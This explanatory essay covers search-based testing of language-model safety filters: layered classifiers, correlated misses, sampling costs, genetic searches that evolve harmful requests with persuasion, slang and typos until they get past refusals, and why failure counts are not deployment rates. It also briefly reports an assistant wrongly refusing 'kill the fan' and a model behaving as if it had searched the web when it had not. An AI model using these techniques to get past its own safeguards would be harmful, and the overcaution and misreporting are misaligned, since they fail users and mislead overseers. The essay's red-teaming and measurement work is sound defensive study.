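# Can search-based testing estimate how often a language model's safety filter fails in deployment?

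## What is a safety filter's deployment failure rate, and why is it hard to measure?

Search-based testing uses a program to find faults in software. The program generates test inputs, scores each by how close it came to making the software fail, and builds the next round from the highest-scoring inputs. Testing a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) this way finds requests that a safety filter should have stopped but didn't.

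A safety filter's deployment failure rate is the probability that a request, drawn from the mix the system receives in real use, ends with harmful content getting through. Developers would like to know this rate before they release a model. They can't get it from the number of failures a search finds, which may be in the hundreds, because the search is designed to find failures and most users aren't looking for them. The rate is hard to measure because it is very small for a decent filter, and measuring a small rate takes many test requests.

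### Layers, misses and wrongful blocks

A safety filter, in the broad sense, is any layer meant to stop harmful content. One layer is the main model itself, which developers train to refuse certain requests. Other layers are classifiers, usually smaller models that only sort text into harmful and harmless. Some classifiers check the request before the main model answers, while others check the answer as the model generates it and can cut it off. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards for the company's model Astra, lists trained refusals, system-level safety classifiers and offline detection. Offline detection checks answers that have already gone out, so it may help against a repeat offender but can't prevent the original failure.

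Anthropic uses a more complicated system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that reads each answer together with the request behind it, since an answer can look harmless on its own. Running large classifiers on all traffic takes too much compute, so a lightweight probe on the model's internal activations screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones on to them. This system, called a cascade, blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it. It therefore misses anything that either stage misses, contrary to the usual intuition that adding layers reduces misses. Two stages that each missed 1% of harmful exchanges, independently, would together miss almost 2%, so the first stage has to flag generously.

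A safety filter can err by letting harmful content through (a miss, or failure) or by stopping harmless content (a wrongful block). Wrongful blocks are much easier to count because every block leaves a record that staff can inspect. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system flags 0.05% of production traffic. The earlier version, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised refusals by 0.38% on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or 19 conversations. Some of these flags and refusals will have been justified, so both figures are closer to upper bounds on wrongful blocks than to estimates of them. Neither figure measures misses, which are unmarked among the 99.95% of traffic that the system did not flag.

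### When two layers miss together

Developers stack layers in the hope that one catches what another misses. The usual argument is that if two layers each miss 1% of harmful content, and each can block content on its own (unlike the stages of a cascade), the pair should miss 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. This holds only if the errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one layer doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other.

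There is reason to doubt that, because some harmful requests are hard for both layers to recognise. Suppose both layers catch all of the easiest nine tenths of harmful requests, and each misses 10% of the remaining tenth, independently within that tenth. Each layer still misses 1% of harmful requests overall. But 1% of the hardest tenth gets past both layers. That is 0.1% of all harmful requests, ten times the 0.01% we get by multiplying the layers' overall miss rates.

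Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the general case as

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

where p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates of the two layers and ρ is the correlation between their misses on the same inputs. With ρ = 0 only the product remains. With two layers at 1% each, a correlation of just 0.1 already gives 0.11%, and at ρ = 1 the second layer adds nothing at all.

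In practice, the correlation between layers depends on how they are built. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured it for gates on the actions of AI agents (models that use tools, and so can delete a database or publish a password), using 560 actions that the gates should have blocked. Two language-model gates each missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both gates would miss the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time, or in 29 cases. A gate made of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% alone and 1.3% when paired with one of the language models, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. So the joint miss rate of layers built on different principles may be close to the product of their individual miss rates, though the 1.3% rests on seven cases and its 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%. The test also didn't include attacks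 adapted to the gates. The correlation between the two language models' misses works out to about 0.43. If the same correlation held for two layers that each miss 1%, their joint miss rate would be 0.44%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed used an attacker who knew the defences. They put seven safeguards around two older open models and ran automated attacks against each. No pair of safeguards appeared more diverse than two independent runs of the same attack on a model with no safeguard, whose successes correlated at 0.62. The model produces some kinds of harmful content more readily than others, which explained much of the overlap in successful attacks. They also found that three questions are often treated as one: whether an attacker can achieve the same harmful goals past each layer by tailoring a prompt to it, whether a single prompt gets past both layers, and what an attacker achieves against all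 the layers together. Answering one does not answer the others, and the formula above applies only to layers reading the same prompt.

Adding layers increases wrongful blocks, because any one layer can stop a harmless request. On harmless test prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted a false-refusal rate of 0.60 from the layers measured singly and found 0.83 for the whole stack. I would not put much weight on the exact figures for a modern system, but missed harmful requests and wrongful blocks both need to be measured on the assembled filter, not calculated by multiplying the layers' separate rates.

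### The rate and the numbers people mistake for it

A model picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and give a harmful answer to the same request the next time. A request's per-query failure probability is the chance that a newly sampled response to it is a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the elicitation probability, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls it query risk.

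For many requests, the probability of a harmful answer is neither zero nor one, so a single answer is a poor guide to a request's risk. Angell and colleagues put 313 plainly worded harmful requests to several small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 sampled answers to each request, 74% of the requests had drawn at least one harmful answer. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that about 5.5% of outputs from the model in its first experiment failed even with the randomness setting (the "temperature") at zero.

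Write p(x) for the per-query failure probability of request x, and D(x) for the share of real traffic that x makes up. The deployment failure rate is then

r = Σ D(x) · p(x)

which is the average of the per-query failure probabilities, with each request counting as often as it occurs.

A hypothetical safety filter fails on only two types of request. Type A is rare, and the filter handles it poorly. Type B is ten times as common, but the filter fails on a smaller share of those requests.

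| Request type | Share of traffic | Per-query failure probability | Failures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1 |
| B | 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 2 |
| All others | 99.89% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 3 |

The deployment failure rate is 3 in 100,000. Type B causes two thirds of the failures, even though a type A request is five times as likely to break the filter. A tester who ranked the two types by how easily they break the filter would therefore be wrong about which contributes more to the failure rate.

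The miss rate among harmful requests is much larger than the deployment failure rate. If A and B are the only harmful requests in the traffic, they make up 110 of every 100,000 requests, and 3 of those 110 get through. That is a miss rate of 2.7%, about 900 times the deployment rate. Published figures are often miss rates like this. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations (a jailbreak is a request worded to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's other 8.5% is one layer's miss rate on requests chosen to be hard. Converting it to a deployment rate would require knowing how common such requests are and how many of the misses the other layers catch.

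Another measure is the chance of at least one failure in n requests. If requests are drawn independently from the traffic, this chance is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, which grows with the number of requests even if r stays the same. In the example, it is 26% over 10,000 requests and 95% over 100,000. Jones and colleagues call the corresponding quantity for a given set of requests the aggregate risk, 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), and care about it because a single failure is catastrophic for some harms. Angell and colleagues give the case of a million queries a day with a failure probability of one in a million, which averages one failure a day. The chance of at least one failure on any given day is about 63%.

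The risk of the worst single request also differs from the deployment rate. In the example it is 10%, the figure for type A. If type A became a hundred times rarer, the worst-request risk would stay at 10%, while the deployment rate would fall from 3 to about 2 in 100,000. The most damaging find from a search gives something close to this maximum.

All of these numbers also depend on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) forecasts incidents by multiplying a failure probability by the expected number of queries, so its forecasts change with the definition. One model it tested produced gibberish in 6.1% of its outputs. Another produced hardly any but failed to refuse in 14.1%. Which model looks worse, and by how much, depends on whether gibberish counts as a failure. The judge (the person, rule or model that applies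 the definition to each test) also makes mistakes.

### What naive sampling costs

The obvious way to estimate r, called naive sampling, is to draw requests from the deployment distribution, run them, and count the failures. This method needs no model of where the failures lie, and it is unbiased if the traffic sample is representative and the judge is reliable, but it requires a great many tests.

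A filter with failure rate r passes n independent tests with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when r is about 3/n. So n tests without a failure rule out rates above about 3/n at 95% confidence, but not lower rates. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who might mistake a record of zero complications for zero risk. Testers of language models can make the same mistake. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) observes that two thousand runs of a model typically show no failure, "but zero is not a rate". The filter in the example would pass all 2,000 tests 94% of the time. The tester could then correctly claim a rate below 0.15%, but that bound is fifty times the true rate.

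An estimate based on only a few failures is imprecise. Ten failures in 10,000 tests suggest a rate of 0.1%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%, a nearly fourfold range. (Angell and colleagues use this case to show the limits of their own brute-force estimates, though they print the upper end ten times too low.) Three failures in 100,000 tests, the expected result in the example, give an interval of 0.6 to 8.8 per 100,000.

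When the failure rate r is small, the standard error of an estimate from n tests is about 1/√(nr) times the rate itself, where nr is the expected number of failures. Getting the standard error down to 10% of the rate therefore takes about 100 failures, however many tests are needed to find them.

| True failure rate | Tests for a 10% standard error | Chance that 10,000 tests show no failure |
|---|---|---|
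| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | below 0.01% |
| 3 in 100,000 | 3.3 million | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 million | 99% |

Each of those tests needs a verdict from the judge as well as an answer from the model.

A developer with access to its own traffic can get some way down this table. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did so at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They kept the opening of each conversation, had the new model write the next reply, and had another model grade it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003%, which happens to be the failure rate in the example. Below that the method runs out: they note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation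 of a million. (The chance that it does is just under 10%.)

Their largest error was for a category in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later observed 35.2. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. The intervals above cover only sampling error, so a larger sample would have narrowed the interval around the wrong rate.

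Naive sampling also wastes most of its tests on requests that the filter would never fail on. In the example, about 10 of 100,000 tests would be of type A and 100 of type B, and the filter would never fail on the other 99,890. Real failures seem to cluster in a similar way, at least in some settings. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, by Kim, Gu and colleagues, found that a small subset of inputs accounted for most of the errors of three language models, though on school mathematics problems and not on harmful requests. Such clustering makes a targeted search appealing.

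### An older version of the problem

Engineers faced this difficulty long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli examined how much testing it would take to show that a program, such as one controlling an aircraft, has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a program fails about once every 10 billion hours. On average, one copy would have to run for over a million years to produce a single failure, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years.

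Butler and Finelli also considered an approach that resembles stacking safety layers, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the versions vote. If each version fails independently once in a million runs, two of three will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment that Butler and Finelli recount, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than independent failures would produce. When the versions are very reliable, tests of feasible length can refute independence but never confirm it. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the versions fail together once in 10 million. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the versions fail independently and so fail together only once in 10 billion hours, which would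 understate the true rate a thousandfold.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, although the standard's drafters recognise that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Testing is more practical for safety filters than for flight software. Butler and Finelli granted that testing can work for a system that receives inputs slowly and that testers can run fast. A flight controller takes in data ten times a second, so one failure in a billion missions means fewer than 3 failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. A chat filter handles separate requests, thousands of copies can run at once, and the rates at issue are more like one in 100,000 or one in 10 million. A hundred million tests would be expensive, but a big developer could afford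 them.

Their argument about independence also applies to safety filters, and the difficulty is eased less here. If two layers each miss 1 in 10,000 harmful requests, multiplying the rates, assuming independence, gives a joint miss rate of 1 in 100 million. Showing that by testing would take about 300 million harmful requests with no joint miss.

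## How does a genetic search find rare failures?

Unlike naive sampling, a genetic search uses the results of earlier tests to choose new ones. It keeps the tests that came closest to causing a failure, recombines and alters them, and runs the new versions. This takes fewer tests than naive sampling only if some tests that don't cause a failure come measurably closer to causing one than others do.

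### Testing as optimisation

Engineers developed search-based testing for ordinary programs. No general procedure can construct the right test input for every program, which McMinn (2004) gives in *Search-based Software Test Data Generation* as a reason researchers turned to heuristic search. Slides from EvoSuite, a project that generates tests for Java programs, describe the change from conventional research as writing a function that scores tests instead of a method that constructs them. This is called the fitness function, and engineers look for a failure by searching for the test with the best score.

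*Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri, 2025) gives a minimal example. A program prints one message if its input x equals 42 and another message otherwise, and the tester wants to trigger the first. If x can be any 32-bit integer, a random guess has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of succeeding. The tester can instead score each input by its distance from the target, |x − 42|. An input of 1,000 scores 958 and an input of 900 scores 858, so the search tries lower numbers next. If it lengthens its steps while the score improves, it needs at most several hundred tries.

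Researchers picture this as a fitness landscape, in which neighbouring points are tests that differ by a small change and the height of each point is its score. In the example, the landscape is a single valley with 42 at the bottom. Requests to a language model don't lie on a number line, so the tester has to decide which requests count as neighbours and how to measure closeness to failure.

### Two generations by hand

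One way to do both is to describe each request by a few features. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) does this in a testing framework from BMW and the Technical University of Munich, with an in-car navigation assistant as an example. The small version below is hypothetical but follows the same procedure.

A driver asks the assistant for a venue (restaurant, café, bar or bakery) with a minimum rating (3.5, 4, 4.5 or 5) in a certain tone (polite, neutral or slangy). That makes 48 combinations. A judge scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (exactly right), and a score below 0.25 counts as a failure. The assistant has several small weaknesses that the tester doesn't know about, and their effects add up. Asking for a bakery lowers the score by 0.3, and asking for a bar lowers it by 0.1. Minimum ratings of 4, 4.5 and 5 lower it by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Slang lowers it by 0.3 and a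 neutral tone by 0.1. Only slangy requests for a bakery rated at least 4.5 or 5 score below 0.25, so 2 of the 48 combinations are failures.

| Test | How it arose | Venue | Minimum rating | Tone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Random | Restaurant | 5 | Polite | 0.7 |
| B | Random | Bar | 3.5 | Slangy | 0.6 |
| C | Random | Bakery | 4 | Polite | 0.6 |
| D | Random | Café | 4 | Neutral | 0.8 |
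| E | From B and C, then mutated | Bar | 5 | Polite | 0.6 |
| F | From B and C | Bakery | 4 | Slangy | 0.3 |
| G | From E and F | Bakery | 5 | Slangy | 0.1 |
| H | From E and F | Bar | 4 | Polite | 0.8 |

STELLAR stores each test as numbers. It represents a venue by its position in a list, but the order of that list has no meaning. Ratings do have an order, so STELLAR divides each rating's position, counting from 0, by the number of possible ratings, which turns 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5 into 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The search can then move a rating to a nearby value, but it can only change a venue by replacing it with another.

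The program draws the first population, tests A to D, at random, and each test is a combination of features. Rules can remove combinations that make no sense. For example, STELLAR drops the type of food from a request for a car repair shop. A language model writes each combination as a request, the assistant answers, and the judge scores the answer. This score is the test's fitness. None of the four tests fails, but B and C score lowest.

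**Selection.** In a tournament, the program picks two tests at random and keeps the one closer to failure. It compares A with B and C with D, and keeps B and C as the parents of the next tests.

**Crossover** swaps one or more features between the parents. Here it swaps their tones, which gives a polite request for a bar rated 3.5 and a slangy request for a bakery rated 4. The second request, F, combines a weakness from each parent and scores 0.3.

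**Mutation.** The program occasionally changes a feature at random. It changes the rating in the first of the two new tests from 3.5 to 5, which produces E.

In the survival step, the six tests compete for four places in the population, and F, B, C and E stay. A drops out, but its rating of 5 remains in E.

In the second generation, F beats B, E wins a tie against C, and the two winners swap ratings. One of the resulting tests, G, is a slangy request for a bakery rated 5. It scores 0.1 and fails. The program saves all eight tests in an archive and extracts the failures when the time or budget runs out.

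This example uses favourable random draws, so it shows how the search works but not how fast it typically is. Eight different combinations drawn at random would include a failure about 31% of the time. The search has an advantage because each weakness lowers the score by itself, so selection can accumulate weaknesses one at a time. If bakeries, high ratings and slang lowered the score only in combination, A to F would all score 1 and the search would have no basis for choosing among them.

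### STELLAR's safety study

In their safety study, Sorokin and colleagues applied the same procedure to harmful requests. They describe each request by eight features, which cover content, style and perturbation. The content feature is one of 13 categories of harm. Style features include politeness, slang and the use of persuasion, and perturbation features include typing errors, missing words and filler words. The language model Dolphin 3 writes a request for each combination of features, with five requests from a public dataset as examples.

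The population holds 20 tests. A two-hour run executes about 1,000 tests, or roughly 50 generations. Each of a test's eight features has a 12% chance of mutating, so about one feature changes per test. The writing model can produce nearly the same request twice, so the program also compares the requests' embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) and removes near-duplicates.

The fitness score comes from a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, which rates each answer from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). The search tries to minimise this score. After the search, the same model gives each answer a yes-or-no verdict, which alone determines what counts as a failure and allows comparison with earlier work. The judge makes mistakes in both the scores and the verdicts.

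Sorokin and colleagues ran the search six times on each of six models. The failure ratio, meaning failures found divided by tests run, ranged from 27% for GPT-5-chat to 80% for Mistral 7B, a small open model. On average, the ratio was 2.2 times that of the best competing method. Because the search evolved its tests to cause failures, these ratios don't measure how often users' requests cause them.

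The safety filter in this study was each model's own trained refusal. The study sent harmful requests to standalone models and did not test a separate classifier that screens requests or answers.

The search space in the safety study was also smaller than the example Sorokin and colleagues use to motivate the method. In that example, eight features with five values each give over 390,000 combinations, which would take more than 20 days to run at five seconds a test. They count only 5,600 combinations in the safety study, and a tester could run each of these once in under eight hours at the same speed. One run of the search tests up to 18% of them. The result therefore shows that the search finds failures faster, but not that it finds failures an exhaustive test of the same features would have missed. However, a tester could word each combination in many ways, so running each one once would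 not cover every possible prompt.

The navigation studies are a harder case, with 11.7 million combinations. Their failure ratios ran from 24% to 39%, and the average gain was 2.5-fold. A BMW specialist with seven years' experience reviewed nine types of failure from the industrial version of the assistant and recognised seven from earlier testing, one in a somewhat different form. The other two were new. In the first, a misspelling or similar change led the assistant to misread the name of a place. In the second, the assistant showed the driver technical output, such as a database filter to apply. STELLAR accounted for 83% of the failures of the first type and 60% of the second. These high shares are not surprising, because STELLAR found more failures overall, but the new types are better evidence of its usefulness than another few hundred familiar failures would have been.

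### What the feedback adds

A gain of 2.2 times depends on which methods the search is compared with. One of them was *ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025), which tests every combination of 14 categories of harm, 6 writing styles and 5 persuasion techniques, 420 in all. A language model writes three requests for each combination, which makes 1,260 tests, and another model judges the answers. The writing model has examples of requests that worked before, and in one version it can look up recent news. But ASTRAL works without feedback. Its plan is fixed at the start, so even a combination that produces three failures gets no further tests.

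Ugarte and colleagues compared ASTRAL with 1,260 requests drawn evenly from a public dataset. On five of seven models, at least two of ASTRAL's three versions found more than twice as many failures as the dataset did. On the other two, Llama 3 and Vicuna, the best version found only 22% and 31% more. Some of the advantage may come from the age of the dataset, since developers can train their models on public test requests. Using news raised the count on Llama 2, the oldest of the open models, from 21 failures to 54. *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025) describes how ASTRAL was used to test that model before its release.

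The simplest alternative to genetic search is random search, which draws combinations of features at random and doesn't use earlier results to choose later tests. Unlike naive sampling, it draws from the tester's list of harmful features rather than from real traffic. A third method chooses tests so that, for any four features, every combination of their values appears at least once.

Random search is the most informative comparison because it uses the same features as STELLAR, so any extra failures STELLAR finds come from the feedback. The comparison with ASTRAL is harder to interpret because ASTRAL used its own smaller set of features, and Sorokin and colleagues ran it without live web access. ASTRAL found more failures than both other baselines on only two of the six models. Covering the table evenly therefore gained little over drawing at random, and most of STELLAR's advantage probably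 comes from feedback.

Security testers have had similar results with ordinary software. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (Wienczkowski, 2026), a review of 55 studies, concludes that generating inputs from feedback is substantially better than random exploration at finding vulnerabilities.

### When the score gives no direction

The fitness score guides the search only where it varies. *SHIFT* (2026) defines a plateau as a region where the fitness stays constant and so gives a local search no gradient to follow. The extreme case is a needle in a haystack, where almost the whole landscape is flat and the search gets little or no guidance until it is very close to its target.

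Plateaus are common even in ordinary software. Sahin and colleagues examined 7,029 branches (points where a program takes one of two paths) in 23 web services. For each branch, they started from a random test, changed it step by step, and recorded the fitness. On average, 82% of the steps left the fitness unchanged. The plateaus came mostly from yes-or-no variables and from checks for missing values, neither of which indicates how close a test came to changing the outcome. Only comparisons between two whole numbers, like the one with 42, produced a clear slope.

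They also compared a guided evolutionary search with random steps, running each 30 times. The guided search succeeded in at least half its runs on 1,047 branches (15%) where the random steps did not. Neither method reached that rate on 4,437 branches (63%), where 98% of the steps were flat. So a guided search can do much better than a random one on some targets but be of little use on most.

A safety filter that returns only "blocked" or "allowed" presents the same difficulty. Suppose that one in 100,000 of the tests a search can generate gets through. A first population of 20 would have a 99.98% chance of containing only blocked requests. These would all have the same score, so each tournament would pick its winner at random, and the search would need about as many tests to reach its first failure as random search, 100,000 on average. Feedback would help only after that, and only if the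 neighbours of a failing test also tend to fail.

STELLAR avoids this problem because its judge reads the whole answer and can give an intermediate score to one that is partly unsafe. That works for a model that sometimes partly complies, but it would not work for a model that always gives the same short refusal, or for a classifier that replaces the answer with an error message. A developer testing its own classifier could use the score the classifier computes before applying its threshold, but outside testers usually can't see that score. The 2.2-fold gain on trained refusals may therefore not carry over to classifiers, and neither STELLAR study tested this.

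A score can also vary and still lead the search away from a failure. Suppose the navigation assistant also failed on polite requests for a café rated 3.5, while slang continued to lower the scores of all other tests. Selection would fill the population with slangy requests, which would improve the average score but move the search away from the new failure. Lehman and Stanley (2011) call this deception in *Abandoning Objectives*. For example, if a robot's fitness in a maze is its distance to the exit, the search will favour robots that enter a dead end right beside the exit over those that take the long way round.

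Novelty search avoids being misled by deceptive scores, which steer a search away from its goal, by ignoring the goal and favouring whatever behaves differently from earlier attempts. On maze and walking tasks, it significantly outperformed a search that pursued the goal. This does not show that testers of safety filters should ignore closeness to failure, since it is unclear how often their scores are deceptive. One likely source of deception is disagreement between STELLAR's graded and binary judges. If the graded judge gives low scores to answers that are merely rude, the search will use its tests to pursue them even if the binary judge then passes them as safe.

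Scores are also noisy because the model can answer the same request differently each time. A request that triggers a failure 5% of the time might do so in its only trial, and so be kept over one that triggers a failure half the time but didn't in its trial. Repeating each test would reduce the noise, but the search could then try fewer different requests with the same number of queries.

### When the population becomes too similar

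Even with a reliable score, the search narrows once it finds a failure. In the navigation example, G would soon have many descendants, and most of the population would be slangy requests for highly rated bakeries. Crossover between near-identical tests produces similar tests, so the search depends on mutation to reach different ones. STELLAR's rule against duplicates removes requests with nearly the same text, but not requests that expose the same weakness in different words.

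A successor paper, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), addresses this problem by making difference from earlier failures a second goal of the search. The program keeps an archive of distinct failures and again uses embeddings, this time to measure each new test's distance from the nearest archived failure. One test now ranks above another if it scores at least as well on both closeness to failure and distance from the archive, and better on at least one. If the archive already contained a failing request for a bakery, a failing request for a café would score higher on distance than another request for a bakery.

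The program also regularly replaces the worst tests in the population with new ones. Its two versions choose the replacements differently: STELLAR-D draws them at random, while STELLAR-DS draws a batch of candidates for each replacement and takes the one furthest from the archive.

The safety part of the new study used mostly newer models. The table gives the number of distinct failures per two-hour run, averaged over six runs.

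| Model | STELLAR | STELLAR-D | STELLAR-DS | ASTRAL | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 412 | 230 | 251 | 199 | 198 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 269 | 199 | 209 | 111 | 96 |
| GPT-4o | 216 | 96 | 114 | 73 | 77 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 155 | 44 | 39 | 35 | 21 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 99 | 77 | 59 | 50 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91 | 45 | 49 | 27 | 21 |

The two new versions found over 40% fewer failures in total than the original, but still about 50% more than random search. Their failures were also more varied than the original's. Sorokin and colleagues grouped all failures into clusters and compared samples of equal size. On average, STELLAR reached 50% of the clusters, STELLAR-D 60%, STELLAR-DS 58% and random search 65%. On safety, the new versions therefore recovered only part of the variety lost by guiding the search.

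Sorokin and colleagues report no statistically relevant difference in failure counts between STELLAR and its successors on the safety tests, which is hard to reconcile with their own figures. On GPT-4o, for example, STELLAR found 216 ± 17 failures and STELLAR-DS found 114 ± 14. A tester who wants as many failures as possible should probably still use STELLAR.

The study also tested assistants that operate a car's windows, lights and heating, and there guidance did not always help. On BMW's prototype, guided methods found significantly more failures than unguided ones for only one of the three underlying models. Some of the prototype's failures were harmless requests that were wrongly blocked. One assistant refused to "kill the fan", presumably because a safety filter classified the slang as a threat. Testers can therefore use the same kind of search to look for harmless requests that a filter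 blocks, provided that the fitness measures how well the assistant carried them out.

The safety results give some reason to expect larger gains when failures are scarcer. On DeepSeek-V2-16B, where random search found the most failures, STELLAR found 2.1 times as many. On the two models where random search found only 21, STELLAR found 4.3 and 7.5 times as many, although Gemma4-E4B, with a gain of 1.9 times, doesn't fit the pattern. But 21 failures in about 900 tests is still a rate of around 2%, among requests that are all harmful by design. Neither study tested a filter that lets through only one such request in 100,000. Against a filter that strong, random search would usually find no failures in a run of that length, and a guided search would have to rely entirely on near-failures.

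## Do failure counts and coverage figures say how often a filter fails?

A search usually produces a count of failures, the share of tests that failed, and a coverage figure, which is the share of categories on some list that the tests reached. None of these measures how often a filter fails in use. The share of failing tests depends on which requests the search tried, and coverage counts a category that users ask about every day the same as one they never ask about.

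### How far a failure ratio can be from the rate

The hypothetical filter from earlier fails on 10% of type A requests, which make up 1 in 10,000 of its traffic, and on 2% of type B requests, which make up 1 in 1,000. A search runs 1,000 tests on it, 800 of type A and 200 of type B, because type A requests break the filter more easily. The filter fails on about 80 of the A tests and 4 of the B tests. The failure ratio is therefore 8.4%, which is 2,800 times the deployment failure rate of 0.003%.

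On average, the failure ratio is Σ Q(x) · p(x), where Q(x) is the share of the search's tests that use request x. The deployment rate is Σ D(x) · p(x), where D(x) is request x's share of real traffic. The ratio doesn't depend on D(x), so it would stay at 8.4% even if both types became a hundred times rarer in real traffic and the deployment rate fell to 3 in 10 million. Changing the search would change the ratio even if the filter stayed the same. With 200 tests in A and 800 in B, the ratio would be 3.6%.

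The same thing happens with real models. In the follow-up study by Sorokin and colleagues, the guided search STELLAR found 216 failures per run in GPT-4o, while random search found 77. The study averaged about 900 tests a run, so the failure ratios were roughly 24% and 9% for the same model and judge.

In their original study, Sorokin and colleagues sometimes call this ratio a failure rate. They report that it stabilised during each run and take this as confirmation that the search had enough time. That is reasonable for judging a search, but the stable ratio could mislead readers used to naive sampling, where a running proportion settles near the true rate. In a search, the ratio settles near a value that depends on that search's mix of requests.

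### Finding faults and measuring reliability

Software engineers have long treated finding bugs and evaluating reliability as separate jobs. In *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, Bertolino and Strigini describe the first as the obvious role of testing and the second as the less obvious one. They add that testers often move arbitrarily from a finite series of tests to a belief about future reliability.

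Finding failures and estimating how often they occur require different test inputs. Hamlet and Taylor (1990) write in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* that a tester looking for failures should pick peculiar inputs, while a tester looking for confidence in daily performance has to imitate typical use. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, call these debug testing and operational testing. Genetic search is a form of debug testing, and operational testing is the same thing as naive sampling.

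A small number of passed tests supports only a loose bound on the failure rate, even if testers choose the categories cleverly. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that a program has to pass about 4.6 million tests drawn from real use to give 99% confidence that it fails less than once in a million. One passed test in each of 100 categories gives high confidence only that it fails less than about once in 25. By the same reasoning, passing all 1,260 of ASTRAL's tests would support an upper bound of about 0.24% on a model's failure rate at 95% confidence, and only for requests like the ones ASTRAL writes.

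The confusion can affect certificates that people rely on. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer (a program that generates test inputs automatically) helps to certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or what risk of an undiscovered vulnerability was acceptable. Each security researcher decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

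### When repairs lower the deployment rate

Developers can still improve a filter by repairing the failures that searches find. But how much a repair changes the search results may have little to do with how much it helps in deployment. The table shows what happens in the example if a developer fully repairs one type and then runs new tests with the same 800 to 200 split.

| Repair | Failures in 1,000 search tests | Failure ratio | Failures per 100,000 real requests |
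|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 8.4% | 3 |
| Type A | 4 | 0.4% | 2 |
| Type B | 80 | 8.0% | 1 |

Repairing type A cuts the failure ratio by 95% but the deployment rate by only a third. Repairing type B hardly changes the ratio but cuts the deployment rate by two thirds. A developer who ranked repairs by the number of failures found would start with type A.

Frankl and colleagues give a formula for the benefit of testing and repair. They define a failure region as a set of failing inputs that one repair removes. Region i has a failure rate qᵢ, the chance that a single input from real use falls in it, and a detection rate dᵢ, the chance that a single test does. If developers repair every region in which a test fails, the expected failure probability after T tests is

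E = Σ qᵢ (1 − dᵢ)ᵀ

In naive sampling, dᵢ equals qᵢ. Frankl and colleagues assume that each input either always fails or never does. For a language model, we can include the per-query failure probability in both rates. Type A then has a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and a detection rate of 8% (80% of the tests are type A, and 10% of those fail). Type B has a failure rate of 2 in 100,000 and a detection rate of 0.4%.

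After 100 search tests, the developer has almost certainly found and repaired type A but has only a 33% chance of having found type B. The expected failure rate in deployment falls from 3 in 100,000 to about 1.3 in 100,000. Naive sampling would need about 50,000 tests to lower it as much. The search is therefore hundreds of times more efficient for improving this filter, even though its failure ratio is useless as an estimate of the deployment rate.

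The search could reduce the expected deployment rate after repairs still further, to about 0.7 in 100,000, by splitting its 100 tests equally between the types. It would find 6 failures on average instead of 8.4, but it would be more likely to find type B. This agrees with a general result from Frankl and colleagues. If the detection rates have a fixed total, there is never an advantage in detecting one region more readily than another that causes more failures in use. A search that ranks tests only by closeness to failure cannot follow that rule, because it has no information about how often requests occur.

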